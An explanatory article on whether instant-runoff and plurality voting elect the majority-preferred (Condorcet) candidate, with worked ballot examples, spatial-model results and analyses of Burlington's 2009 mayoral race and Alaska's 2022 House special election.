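# Instant-Runoff Voting and Plurality Voting: Does Either Reliably Elect the Majority-Preferred Candidate?

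## What do the two rules count, and what is a majority-preferred candidate?

Plurality voting and instant-runoff voting (IRV) each elect one person. Under plurality voting, each voter names a single candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Under IRV, voters rank the candidates. Officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes, transfer those ballots to the voters' next choices, and repeat this until someone has a majority. With only two candidates, both rules always elect the same person. With three or more, they can elect different people, and either can fail to elect a majority-preferred candidate, meaning one whom a majority prefers to each of the others. In the 1780s the French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet argued that this candidate should win, and voting theorists have judged election rules by this standard ever since.

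### The two counts

A candidate can win under plurality voting without a majority, and in a close three-way race 34 percent can be enough. Most elections in the United States use plurality voting, according to Foley and Maskin (2025), a law professor and an economist. They would like to replace both plurality voting and IRV with a rule built on Condorcet's benchmark. In Britain, plurality voting is called first-past-the-post. Felsenthal (2010) used that name for the rule that elected the House of Commons, when Parliament was preparing a referendum on switching to IRV. Voters rejected the change in 2011.

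An IRV count takes more steps:

1. Officials count each ballot for the candidate whom the voter ranked first, the voter's *first preference*.
2. A candidate with more than half of the ballots wins at once.
3. If nobody has that many, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest and move each of those ballots to the highest-ranked candidate still in the race.
4. They count again, and go on eliminating until one candidate has more than half of the ballots still counting.

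Many voters submit *truncated* ballots, which rank only some of the candidates. Once every candidate ranked on a ballot has been eliminated, the ballot is *exhausted* and drops out of the count. A candidate can therefore win a majority of the ballots still in the count with votes from fewer than half of everyone who voted.

IRV takes its name from runoff elections, in which the top two candidates from a first round meet in a second. Foley and Maskin point out that in a three-candidate race, IRV and a runoff produce the same winner if voters rank honestly, since both eliminate one candidate before the final pairing. With four or more candidates, the winners can differ, because IRV eliminates the trailing candidates one at a time, while a runoff eliminates all but the top two at once.

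According to the MIT Election Lab, IRV is called "ranked-choice voting" in the United States, "preferential voting" in Australia and the "alternative vote" in the United Kingdom. Weighill explains in *Ranked choice voting* that the American name covers every system with a ranked ballot, and that IRV is one of infinitely many ways to choose a winner from a set of rankings.

Australia elects its House of Representatives by IRV. Papua New Guinea also uses it to elect its parliament, and Ireland to elect its president, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. In the United States, Alaska and Maine use IRV for statewide races, Hawaii uses it for special federal and county elections, and three counties and 36 cities also use it, according to the MIT Election Lab's June 2026 count. Alaskans adopted IRV in 2020 and narrowly kept it in 2024 (Lopez, 2026, *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice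 voting, top-four primaries*). They kept it again in November 2026, with 53.5 percent voting against repeal in the unofficial count (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*).

### Comparing candidates two at a time

Ranked ballots contain more information than either rule uses. For any two candidates, anyone with the ballots can count how many voters rank each above the other. This count is called a *head-to-head comparison*. With *n* candidates, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such comparisons, so three candidates have three and four candidates have six.

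The *majority-preferred candidate*, technically called the Condorcet winner, is the candidate who wins every head-to-head comparison. A candidate who loses every comparison is the *Condorcet loser*.

A *majority winner* is the first preference of more than half the voters. Such a candidate is always majority-preferred, because those voters alone are enough to win any pairing. But a majority-preferred candidate may not be a majority winner, because a candidate with few first preferences can still beat each rival with a different majority of voters.

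When a candidate has a majority of first preferences, plurality voting and IRV both elect that candidate. In Alaska's 2026 governor's race, for example, Percival reported that Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins had 50.81 percent of first preferences, so officials didn't need to eliminate anybody. Foley and Maskin set such races aside when they compare voting methods, because the two rules can produce different winners only when no candidate has a first-preference majority.

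A voting rule meets the *Condorcet criterion* if it elects the majority-preferred candidate whenever there is one. A *Condorcet failure* is an election that has a majority-preferred candidate whom the rule does not elect. A rule fails the criterion if even one possible set of ballots would produce such a failure, and both plurality voting and IRV fail it. How often a rule succeeds in practice is measured by its *Condorcet efficiency*, the share of elections with a majority-preferred candidate in which the rule elects that candidate.

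These definitions assume that voters rank *sincerely*, which Miller defines in *Complexities of Majority Voting* as ranking candidates in their true order of preference. A sincere voter in a plurality election votes for his or her first preference, so under this assumption, counting only the first preferences on ranked ballots gives the plurality winner. Real voters sometimes abandon a favourite who has no chance, and would not always vote the same way under both rules. The method therefore compares how the two rules count the same preferences, and may not show who would have won an actual plurality election.

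### An election with 100 voters

Suppose three candidates run, L on the left, C in the centre and R on the right, and 100 voters rank them sincerely.

| Voters | First preference | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | L | C | R |
| 34 | R | C | L |
| 16 | C | L | R |
| 12 | C | R | L |

Plurality voting elects L, who has 38 first preferences against 34 for R and 28 for C.

Under IRV, nobody has more than 50 votes in the first round, so officials eliminate C, who has the fewest. Of C's 28 ballots, 16 go to L and 12 to R. L wins the second round by 54 to 46.

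C, however, wins both of its head-to-head comparisons. C's 28 supporters and all 34 of R's prefer C to L, for a total of 62 voters. C's supporters and all 38 of L's prefer C to R, for a total of 66.

| Comparison | Votes for the first-named | Votes for the second-named | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| C against L | 62 | 38 | C |
| C against R | 66 | 34 | C |
| L against R | 54 | 46 | L |

C is the majority-preferred candidate and R is the Condorcet loser. L wins under both rules, so this election is a Condorcet failure for both plurality voting and IRV. L's 54 votes in the final round are a majority only over R, and 62 of the same 100 voters preferred C to L.

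The gap comes from which parts of the ballots each method counts. Plurality voting counts only first preferences. IRV also counts the second preferences of the 28 voters whose candidate has been eliminated. The other 72 voters all rank C second, but only the head-to-head comparisons count those preferences. C is eliminated first even though no voter ranks C last, for reasons that apply to many other elections.

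### When nobody is majority-preferred

Some sets of ballots have no majority-preferred candidate at all. Three voters are enough to show it:

| Voter | First preference | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each candidate loses one comparison by two votes to one. The majority preferences therefore form a *cycle*, even though each voter's own order of preference is consistent.

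The three-voter case is a tie on first preferences, but cycles can also occur without one. Foley and Maskin give an example in which 35 percent of voters rank x-y-z, 34 percent rank y-z-x and 31 percent rank z-x-y. In this electorate, 66 percent prefer x to y, 69 percent prefer y to z, and 65 percent prefer z to x. Plurality voting elects x with 35 percent. IRV eliminates z, whose ballots all transfer to x, and x beats y by 66 to 34. A majority would have preferred z to x, but whichever candidate won, a majority would have preferred another. Neither rule has committed a Condorcet failure, because there was no majority-preferred candidate to elect. Condorcet efficiency therefore excludes cycles, which are very rare in recorded elections.

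From here on, candidates left unranked on a truncated ballot count as tied for last, below every candidate the voter ranked. In the 100-voter election, for example, a ballot that ranks only L counts for L against C and for L against R, but for neither C nor R when those two are compared. A candidate can therefore win a head-to-head comparison with fewer than half of all the ballots, because some voters have expressed no preference between the two.

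### Where the benchmark and the elimination count came from

Ramon Llull, a philosopher in thirteenth-century Spain, studied elections by paired comparison, but his manuscript disappeared and the idea was not rediscovered for some 500 years. Condorcet took it up in a 1785 book on probability and collective decisions. In Barnett's translation in *The French Connection* (2020), he objected that a voter who names A in an ordinary election does not reveal whether they think B is better than C. A plurality ballot therefore cannot show whether the winner was majority-preferred, and when a plurality election fails to elect the majority-preferred candidate, it leaves little evidence of the failure.

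Condorcet illustrated the point with 60 voters. A has 23 first preferences, B has 19 and C has 18. All of A's and B's supporters put C second. Of C's supporters, 16 prefer B to A and two prefer A to B. C therefore beats A by 37 to 23 and beats B by 41 to 19, while B beats A by 35 to 25. A wins the plurality count but is the Condorcet loser. Condorcet remarked that the candidate the voters really preferred was the one with the fewest votes.

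He aimed that remark at plurality voting, but it also bears on IRV, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes. An IRV count of his figures eliminates C first, transfers 16 of C's ballots to B and two to A, and elects B by 35 to 25. Both rules therefore miss the majority-preferred candidate, C, in Condorcet's example. Plurality voting elects A, who loses to both other candidates in head-to-head comparisons, while IRV elects B, who beats A but loses to C.

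IRV came into use much later. Reformers in Europe devised the single transferable vote, a ranked system for filling several seats at once, in the 1850s. According to the MIT Election Lab, William Robert Ware, an architect and MIT professor, adapted it in the 1870s to elect a single winner in elections at Harvard. Queensland used a shortened version in an 1893 election, eliminating all but two candidates after the first count. The Australian House of Representatives adopted the full method in 1918, according to EBSCO.

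In *Methods of Election*, the mathematician Edward Nanson (1882) required that a voting method be unable to produce a result "contrary to the wishes of the majority", and set out to show that none of the methods then in use met this condition. One of them was "Ware's method", which the Senate of the University of Melbourne had recently adopted. His description of it matches a modern IRV count, including the shortcut that lets officials eliminate several trailing candidates at once if together they have fewer votes than the next one up, because none of them could catch up even with all the others' votes. Nanson wrote that this method was mentioned by Condorcet, "but only to be condemned", which suggests that Condorcet himself saw the weakness of elimination counts.

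Elsewhere in the paper, Nanson credits Condorcet with using head-to-head comparisons to show that both the single vote and Ware's method were "erroneous". He cites a page of Condorcet's collected works but doesn't quote it, so the attribution rests on Nanson's reading. It is easy to believe, because the 60-voter example already shows the failure. In a passage that Nanson does quote, Condorcet called comparing candidates two by two the only rigorous way to find the majority's wish, but conceded that the method was very long and might leave no candidate ahead of all the others. Twenty candidates would require 190 comparisons, and forty would require 780.

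Nanson objected that Ware's method can reject a candidate whom a majority considers better than each of the others. He still thought it "a great improvement" on plurality voting, because it can never elect the Condorcet loser. To show how weak a winner it can still elect, he imagined a long list of candidates from A down to R, each of whom a majority prefers to everyone further down. Plurality voting may elect R. Ware's method may exclude A, then B, then C, and so on until only Q and R remain, and then elect Q.

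## How can instant-runoff eliminate the majority-preferred candidate, and when can it not?

IRV can fail to elect a majority-preferred candidate, M, only by eliminating M while three or more candidates remain. If M reaches the last two, M wins, because the last round is a head-to-head comparison and M wins all of those. Truncated ballots don't change this, because a ballot that ranks neither finalist counts for neither of them, both in the last round and in a head-to-head comparison.

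Officials can also stop earlier, as soon as a candidate has a majority of the ballots still counting. No rival can have such a majority while M is in the race. If a rival X did, all of X's ballots would rank X above M, fewer ballots could rank M above X, and the exhausted ballots would rank neither. X would then beat M head-to-head, which contradicts the assumption that M beats every rival.

With three candidates, only the first round determines whether IRV elects the majority-preferred candidate, M, if there is one. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, state that IRV elects someone else if and only if M has the fewest first preferences. Plurality voting elects M only if M has the most. Ties aside, both methods therefore elect M when M is first in first preferences, only IRV does when M is second, and neither does when M is third.

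| M's place on first preferences | Plurality voting | IRV |
|---|---|---|
| First | Elects M | Elects M |
| Second | Misses M | Elects M |
| Third | Misses M | Misses M |

The table has no row in which plurality voting elects M and IRV does not, because M cannot have both the most first preferences and the fewest. So in a three-candidate race, IRV is never worse than plurality voting by Condorcet's standard, and it is better whenever M comes second in first preferences. In the 100-voter election, C came third with 28 first preferences, so neither rule elected C.

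Whenever either rule fails to elect the majority-preferred candidate, M, in a three-candidate race, there is also a *spoiler*, a losing candidate whose removal would change the winner. If the rule elects X, removing the third candidate leaves only M and X, and M wins because a majority prefers M to X.

Instant-runoff can eliminate a candidate, M, who would beat every rival one-on-one. According to Morton (2025) in *The Australian Vote*, a defence of IRV by a close observer of Australian elections, this requires that M has no majority of first preferences, that M has fewer votes at some stage than either of the eventual finalists, and that a majority prefers M to each of them. Morton concedes that these conditions look hard to reconcile, but they can easily all hold when M is the second choice of a great many voters. Politics arranged from left to right tends to produce such a candidate.

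### Why the middle candidate beats the others

In a simple model, voters' opinions are spread evenly along a line from 0 on the far left to 100 on the far right. Candidates have positions on the same line, and each voter ranks them from nearest to farthest. The *median voter*, at 50, has half of the electorate on each side.

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved the *median voter theorem*, which says that on a line like this one, the candidate nearest the median voter is majority-preferred. Let M be that candidate, and suppose a rival stands to M's right. Voters to the left of the midpoint between the two prefer M. The median voter is nearer to M than to the rival, so the median voter and everyone further left are on M's side of the midpoint, and together they are more than half of the electorate. The same argument with left and right swapped covers rivals to M's left. The proof doesn't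 require voters to be evenly spread, though an even spread makes the arithmetic below easier.

Black was thinking of committees, and his procedure put every motion against every other, as Vlek explains in the lecture slides *Duncan Black*. He did not need voters to measure distances, only to have *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each voter has a favourite position on a shared line and, on each side of it, prefers closer options to more distant ones. With three candidates, this excludes the two of the six possible rankings that put the middle candidate last. A middle candidate can therefore have few first preferences without being anyone's last choice.

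Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that the theorem does not extend to elections in which candidates differ on more than one dimension. If voters care separately about issues such as taxes and immigration, majority preferences can form a cycle, leaving no candidate majority-preferred.

On one dimension, though, there is always a Condorcet winner. *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (2025) observes that when voters are evenly spread, a candidate at exactly 50 would beat, head-to-head, a rival at any other position. But neither IRV nor plurality voting is certain to elect that candidate.

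### The centre squeeze

Suppose L, M and R stand on the line in that order. L is the first preference of everyone from 0 up to the midpoint between L and M. R is the first preference of everyone from the midpoint between M and R up to 100. M gets the stretch between the two midpoints, and its length is exactly half the distance from L to R:

(M + R)/2 − (L + M)/2 = (R − L)/2

M's share of first preferences does not depend on where M stands between L and R, because a step to the left takes some voters from L and loses just as many to R. L and R each gain by moving inward, and all of that gain comes from M. Voting theorists call it a *centre squeeze* when rivals on both sides take so many of a broadly acceptable candidate's first preferences that the candidate is eliminated early.

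In each of these three elections the candidate at 50 is majority-preferred, and only the rivals move:

| Positions of L, M and R | First preferences (%) | Plurality winner | First out under IRV | IRV winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 50, 62 | 45, 11, 44 | L | M | L |
| 25, 50, 90 | 37.5, 32.5, 30 | L | R | M |
| 10, 50, 88 | 30, 39, 31 | M | L | M |

In the first election, M would beat L by 55 to 45 and R by 56 to 44. But the positions of L and R are only 22 points apart, which leaves M with 11 percent of first preferences. IRV eliminates M, transfers 6 points of that support to L and 5 to R, and elects L by 51 to 49. Plurality also elects L, with 45 percent of first preferences, so neither rule elects the majority-preferred candidate.

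The rivals stand further apart in the second election, and M comes second. Plurality voting still elects L. IRV eliminates R, whose supporters all rank M next, and M then beats L by 62.5 to 37.5.

By the third election, both rivals have moved so far out that M has the most first preferences. Both rules elect M.

A small change in one candidate's position can change the result. If R moves inward from 90 to 84 in the second election, R's share rises to 33 percent and M's falls to 29.5. M is now eliminated first, and L beats R by 54.5 to 45.5. R has moved closer to most of the electorate, but the winner is the candidate R's own supporters like least.

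In these elections, IRV improves on plurality voting only when one rival has more first-choice votes than M and the other has fewer. This can't happen when L and R are equally far from an M at 50, because they then have equal shares and M is either first or last. Either both rules elect M or neither does. M goes from last to first as the distance to each rival rises past 33⅓ points, where all three candidates have a third of the vote.

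How often real candidates stand close enough to squeeze M out is an empirical question, but it doesn't require an unusual arrangement. McCune and Wilson note in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) that in three-candidate models of this type, the central candidate often has the fewest first preferences, even when that candidate is closest to the median voter.

When voters and candidates lie on a line, either rule can fail to elect M only if rivals squeeze M from both sides. If M were at the left end, everyone who preferred M to the nearest rival would rank M first. M beats that rival, so a majority would rank M first, and both rules would elect M. The political scientist Bernard Grofman and the sociologist Scott Feld use this argument in their comparison of several voting rules, *If you like the alternative vote (a.k.a. the instant runoff)* (2004).

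The *Coombs rule*, one of the rules they compare, also eliminates candidates one at a time, but it removes the candidate with the most last places instead of the one with the fewest first places. With sincere, single-peaked preferences it always elects M, because M never has the most last places. If M has rivals on both sides, nobody ranks M last, and if all the rivals are on one side, a majority ranks the furthest of them last. In the election at 40, 50 and 62, R is eliminated first, with 51 percent of the last places, and M then beats L. So the trouble with IRV comes from using first preferences to decide whom to eliminate, rather than from elimination itself.

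### How far from the centre can the winner be?

When IRV eliminates the majority-preferred candidate, the winner can be close to the median voter or far away. In the election with candidates at 40, 50 and 62, the winner was only 10 points away. In *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023) found a limit on this distance. If voters are evenly spread and any candidate stands between 16⅔ and 83⅓, the IRV winner also stands in that range, however many others run.

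Their proof uses the half-distance rule and starts at the point in the count when only one candidate, X, remains inside that zone. If X still has rivals on both sides, the nearest rivals on each side are more than 66⅔ points apart, so X has more than a third of the votes. The last-placed of three or more candidates can never have more than a third, so X survives the round. Once X has rivals on only one side, X has a majority.

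The guarantee is loose because the zone covers two-thirds of the electorate. With candidates at 17, 50 and 82, the first-round shares are 33.5, 32.5 and 34 percent. IRV eliminates M, the candidate at 50, and elects the candidate at 82 by 50.5 to 49.5 percent, although M would have beaten that winner by 66 to 34. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that no narrower zone centred on 50 would give the same guarantee.

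Plurality voting has no such zone. Given enough rivals in the right places, it can elect a candidate almost anywhere on the line. Suppose seven candidates stand at 10, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 88. The candidate at 10 has no competition on the left end and wins with 25 percent, ahead of the candidate at 40 with 20 percent. The other five split the rest. The winner is the furthest of the seven from the median voter and is therefore the Condorcet loser. IRV could not have elected that candidate, because five rivals stand inside the zone.

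IRV loses this advantage when the electorate is polarised enough. Tomlinson and colleagues show that the zone widens, and so rules out fewer winners, as voters move from the middle towards the two ends. The effect reverses once each outermost quarter of the line holds more than a third of the voters. Suppose 35 percent of voters stand below 20, another 35 percent stand above 80, and the two halves of the line mirror each other. If at least one candidate runs at 40 or below and at least one at 60 or above, IRV cannot elect anybody between 40 and 60. When only one candidate at 40 or below is left, that candidate is the nearest choice for everyone below 20, who make up more than a third of the electorate. The same is true on the right. Neither candidate can be eliminated while three or more remain, so both reach the final round. A candidate at 50 is eliminated before then, even though they would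 beat either finalist head to head.

### What each rule can guarantee

The line is only a model, and real rankings need not fit it. Some guarantees hold for any set of ballots.

Both rules elect every majority winner, and Morton extends this guarantee to groups of candidates under IRV. If more than half of the voters rank every member of a group above everyone outside it, IRV elects a member of the group. As members are eliminated, those voters' ballots transfer to the remaining members, and if only one is left, that candidate has all of them. M must also belong to the group, because each member beats every outsider, but IRV can still elect the wrong member. In the 100-voter election, 54 voters ranked both L and C above R, so IRV had to elect L or C, and it elected L.

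Plurality voting offers nothing similar, because the members of the group can split the majority's votes between them. Take 100 voters and three candidates:

| Voters | First preference | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | B | A |

Plurality voting elects A with 40 votes, although 60 voters put A last. A would lose to either B or C by 60 to 40, which makes A the Condorcet loser. IRV eliminates C and transfers C's 25 ballots to B, who then beats A by 60 to 40. B also beats C by 75 to 25, so IRV elects the majority-preferred candidate.

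IRV can never elect a Condorcet loser, as Nanson saw in 1882, because the IRV winner beats at least one other candidate in the final round and a Condorcet loser beats nobody. McCune and Wilson note that this guarantee can fail under some ways of handling ties during the eliminations. It holds if officials break ties at random.

Plurality voting probably elected a Condorcet loser in New York's 1970 United States Senate race. James Buckley, the Conservative Party candidate, won while his two more liberal opponents took about 60 percent of the vote between them. Grofman and Feld argue that Buckley would have lost to either one alone. Their argument rests on a reasonable judgement about whom the liberal voters of each party would have chosen next, but it cannot be checked against the ballots because voters did not rank the candidates.

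Neither of these guarantees says when M is safe under IRV. For that, the most useful number is one-third. If M has more than a third of first preferences, IRV always elects M, in three steps:

1. In any round with three or more candidates, the last of them has at most a third of the ballots still counting.
2. M's total never falls during the count, and the number of ballots still counting never rises. M therefore has more than a third in every round.
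3. So M is never last of three or more, reaches the final pairing if the count goes that far, and wins.

Morton points out that M doesn't have to start with more than a third of the votes. Once transfers bring M above a third, M can't be eliminated.

M can also be certain to win with less than a third of first preferences. If M and one rival each have more first preferences than all the other candidates combined, none of the others can overtake either of them, even with transfers from the rest of that group. M and the rival therefore reach the final round, which M wins because a majority prefers M. For example, M is safe with 28 percent if a rival has 46 percent and several others share the remaining 26. Morton calculates that a second-placed candidate needs more than a quarter of first preferences to meet this condition, unless the leader already has a majority.

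Plurality voting has no comparable threshold below half. Suppose 49 voters put A first, 48 put M first, and 3 put a minor candidate first and M second. M beats A by 51 to 49 and, if A's supporters put M second, also beats the minor candidate by a wide margin. But A wins under plurality voting. In a larger electorate, M could lose with a share of first preferences arbitrarily close to half, so only a share above half guarantees that M wins.

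### Can plurality voting succeed where IRV fails?

With three candidates it cannot, for the reason given by the table of first, second and third places. A fourth candidate changes this, because M now has to survive two rounds of elimination, and the order can change between them. Here is an election in which it does:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | C | A | B | D |
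| 28 | A | C | B | D |
| 27 | B | C | A | D |
| 8 | D | A | C | B |
| 7 | D | B | C | A |

C beats A by 64 to 36, B by 66 to 34 and D by 85 to 15, and so is majority-preferred. C also has the most first preferences, 30, and plurality voting elects C. The IRV count goes differently:

| Round | C | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 28 | 27 | 15 |
| 2 | 30 | 36 | 34 | Out |
| 3 | Out | 66 | 34 | Out |

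D is eliminated first, and D's ballots transfer to A and B, putting both ahead of C. All 15 of D's supporters rank C above one of A and B, but none ranks C next after D, so C gains no votes and falls from first place to last in one round. C is then eliminated, and A wins.

These rankings could not come from voters on a line. With single-peaked preferences, only the two candidates at the ends can be anyone's last choice, but here three candidates are ranked last by some voters (D by 85, B by 8 and A by 7). This is consistent with Grofman and Feld's proof that when preferences are single-peaked and at most four candidates run, IRV elects M whenever plurality voting does.

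Suppose four candidates stand on a line and M, the majority-preferred candidate, leads on first preferences. IRV can fail to elect M only if M falls from first to last when the count goes from four candidates to three, so both of the other survivors must gain votes from the first elimination. An eliminated candidate's votes go only to the nearest candidate on either side, so the eliminated candidate must have stood between those two survivors, with M at one end of the line. But a candidate at the end can be majority-preferred only with a majority of first preferences, in which case M has already won.

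With five candidates, the protection no longer holds even on a line, because two separate eliminations can each add votes to one of M's neighbours. Grofman and Feld place candidates A to E at 9, 29, 50, 71 and 91, with voters evenly spread, which gives them 19, 20.5, 21, 20.5 and 19 percent of the vote. C is majority-preferred and wins under plurality voting. IRV eliminates A and E, which raises B and D to 39.5 percent each, and then eliminates C, which still has 21 percent. The example is fragile because it needs five candidates with almost equal support, and Grofman and Feld cite simulations in which IRV does better than plurality voting overall.

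Tomlinson and colleagues strengthened the four-candidate result for voters who rank candidates by distance and are symmetrically distributed around the centre. With up to four candidates, the IRV winner is never further from the centre than the plurality winner, even in elections where neither rule picks the most central candidate. With five or more, the IRV winner can be further from the centre than the plurality winner.

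### A candidate who is nobody's first choice

IRV is certain to elect the majority-preferred candidate, M, if M has more than a third of first preferences. But M can be majority-preferred with any smaller share, even none. Suppose 34 voters rank A first and D second, 33 rank B first and D second, and 33 rank C first and D second. The supporters of B and C all prefer D to A, so D beats A by 66 to 34. D also beats B and C, each by 67 to 33. D is therefore majority-preferred, but plurality voting gives D no votes and IRV eliminates D first.

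A majority-preferred candidate, M, can have no first preferences only in a race with at least four candidates. With three, the other two would share all the first preferences, and barring an exact tie, one of them would have a majority. That candidate, not M, would then be majority-preferred.

A similar example from Morton shows how little of the rankings an IRV count uses. Forty voters rank the candidates A-C-B-D, 35 rank them B-C-D-A and 25 rank them D-C-B-A. Everyone's second choice, here C, again beats each of the others head-to-head but is eliminated first, with no first-choice votes. D is eliminated next, and B beats A by 60 to 40.

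Now let 16 of D's 25 supporters swap their second and third choices, so that they rank B above C. B now beats C by 51 to 49 and also beats A and D, which makes B the majority-preferred candidate. IRV still elects B, so a Condorcet failure has become a success, yet every total in every round is the same as before. C had no votes to lose, and D's ballots transfer to B either way because C has already been eliminated. Telling the two elections apart would therefore require the full rankings on the ballots, not just the round-by-round totals that officials announce on election night.

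## What happened in Burlington in 2009 and Alaska in 2022?

Burlington, Vermont, and Alaska released the rankings on individual ballots, which let analysts work out every head-to-head comparison in Burlington's 2009 mayoral election and Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House. In both races, IRV eliminated the majority-preferred candidate because he was in last place when three candidates remained. A plurality count of the same ballots would not have elected him either. In *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) found no other elections in which IRV failed to elect the majority-preferred candidate.

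### Burlington's 2009 election for mayor

Burlington voters adopted IRV for mayoral elections in 2005, with 64 percent in favor. Bob Kiss of the Vermont Progressive Party, which is to the left of the Democrats, won the first IRV election in 2006. Progressives and their allies had held the mayor's office for all but two years since Bernie Sanders won it in 1981.

Kiss ran again in 2009. Kurt Wright, a Republican, led with 2,951 first preferences, or 32.9 percent. Kiss had 2,585, the Democrat Andy Montroll 2,063, the independent Dan Smith 1,306 and the Green candidate James Simpson 35. Smith, Simpson and the write-in candidates together had fewer votes than Montroll, so officials eliminated them all after the first round. Montroll gained the most from their ballots, with 491 votes to 396 for Kiss and 343 for Wright, but he was still third.

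Graham-Squire and McCune's ballot table shows how voters ranked the final three candidates. Its totals differ from the official ones by at most three votes per candidate.

| Ballots | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,513 | Wright | Montroll | Kiss |
| 495 | Wright | Kiss | Montroll |
| 1,289 | Wright | None | None |
| 2,043 | Kiss | Montroll | Wright |
| 371 | Kiss | Wright | Montroll |
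| 568 | Kiss | None | None |
| 1,332 | Montroll | Kiss | Wright |
| 767 | Montroll | Wright | Kiss |
| 455 | Montroll | None | None |

Wright had 3,297 votes at this point, Kiss 2,982 and Montroll 2,554. Officials eliminated Montroll and transferred 1,332 of his ballots to Kiss and 767 to Wright, while the other 455 were exhausted. Kiss won the final round by 4,314 to 4,064.

The head-to-head comparisons also include the second choices of Wright's and Kiss's supporters. Against Kiss, for example, Montroll gets his own 2,554 ballots plus the 1,513 on which Wright's supporters ranked him second.

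| Comparison | Votes for the first-named | Votes for the second-named | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montroll against Kiss | 4,067 | 3,477 | 53.9% |
| Montroll against Wright | 4,597 | 3,668 | 55.6% |
| Kiss against Wright | 4,314 | 4,064 | 51.5% |

Montroll also beat the candidates eliminated earlier in head-to-head comparisons. Bristow-Johnson (2023), in *The failure of Instant Runoff to accomplish the purpose*, counted 4,570 votes for Montroll against 2,997 for Smith, and Montroll's lead over Simpson was far larger. Montroll was therefore the majority-preferred candidate in the full field as well as among the last three.

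A plurality count of these ballots would have elected Wright, who lost head-to-head to both Montroll and Kiss. IRV elected Kiss, who beat Wright but lost to Montroll. Wright was therefore the worst of the three by Condorcet's standard, but he was not the Condorcet loser of the whole election because he narrowly beat Smith and easily beat Simpson.

Wright was also a spoiler under IRV. Without him, Montroll would have faced Kiss in the final round and won by about 590 votes. FairVote, a group that campaigns for IRV, nevertheless called the election a success because IRV had prevented a spoiler effect that would have occurred under plurality voting. The ballots support the claim about plurality voting. Among the last three candidates, Wright would have won a plurality count, but if either Kiss or Montroll had not run, the other would have won. IRV therefore reduced the number of spoilers among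 these three from two to one.

Bristow-Johnson, a Burlington resident, argues that IRV misled Wright's supporters. The system's advocates had promised that people could rank their favourite first without helping the candidate they liked least. By his count, 1,510 voters put Wright first and Montroll second. If 371 of them had put Montroll first instead, Wright would have had 2,923 votes, Montroll 2,925 and Kiss 2,981. Officials would then have eliminated Wright, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss.

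### Alaska's special election in August 2022

Alaska's House seat became vacant when Don Young, a Republican, died in March 2022. The special election to replace him was the state's first under a new system, in which candidates of all parties run in a single primary and the top four advance to an IRV election. One of the four, the independent Al Gross, withdrew, leaving the Democrat Mary Peltola and two Republicans, former governor Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) places Palin to the right of Begich.

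Alaska published a *cast vote record*, a file of the rankings on each scanned ballot. In *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, Clelland (2023) used this file to reconstruct the voters' preferences, leaving out write-in candidates, who received fewer than 3,000 votes in total. Her numbers agree with those Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) obtained independently in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*.

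| Ballots | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,407 | Peltola | Begich | Palin |
| 4,645 | Peltola | Palin | Begich |
| 23,747 | Peltola | None | None |
| 34,049 | Palin | Begich | Peltola |
| 3,652 | Palin | Peltola | Begich |
| 21,272 | Palin | None | None |
| 27,053 | Begich | Palin | Peltola |
| 15,467 | Begich | Peltola | Palin |
| 11,290 | Begich | None | None |

The state's rules for unusual ballots were open to some interpretation, and both analyses used readings that reproduced the official totals. The file also omits ballots that officials counted only by hand, according to the Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Results* (2022). Any remaining errors should be tiny compared with the margins, which were thousands of votes.

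Peltola led with 75,799 votes, or 40.2 percent, ahead of Palin with 58,973 and Begich with 53,810. Officials eliminated Begich, and 27,053 of his ballots went to Palin and 15,467 to Peltola. Peltola won by 91,266 to 86,026. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) reports that she was the first Democrat in nearly fifteen years to win a statewide election in Alaska.

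The head-to-head comparisons put Begich first:

| Comparison | Votes for the first-named | Votes for the second-named | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begich against Peltola | 87,859 | 79,451 | 52.5% |
| Begich against Palin | 101,217 | 63,618 | 61.4% |
| Peltola against Palin | 91,266 | 86,026 | 51.5% |

The text of Graham-Squire and McCune's 2023 survey gives a different count for Begich against Peltola, 93,052 to 79,558. This must be a mistake, because the ballot table in the same paper gives Begich only about 87,900 votes, close to the count in the two Alaska papers.

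Begich was therefore the majority-preferred candidate and Palin the Condorcet loser. IRV elected Peltola, who beat Palin but lost to Begich head-to-head. A plurality count also elects her, so IRV did neither better nor worse than plurality voting on these ballots.

Palin was a spoiler under both rules, because without her Begich would have beaten Peltola by 8,408 votes. Graham-Squire and McCune illustrate the oddity with a story in which the electorate chooses Begich when offered only him or Peltola. When told that Palin is also available, the electorate switches to Peltola, even though it likes Palin less than either of the others.

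Alaska's previous system, with party primaries, might have produced the same result. If everyone who preferred one of the two Republicans had voted in a Republican primary, Palin would have beaten Begich by about 5,000 votes. Based on these rankings, she would then have lost to Peltola.

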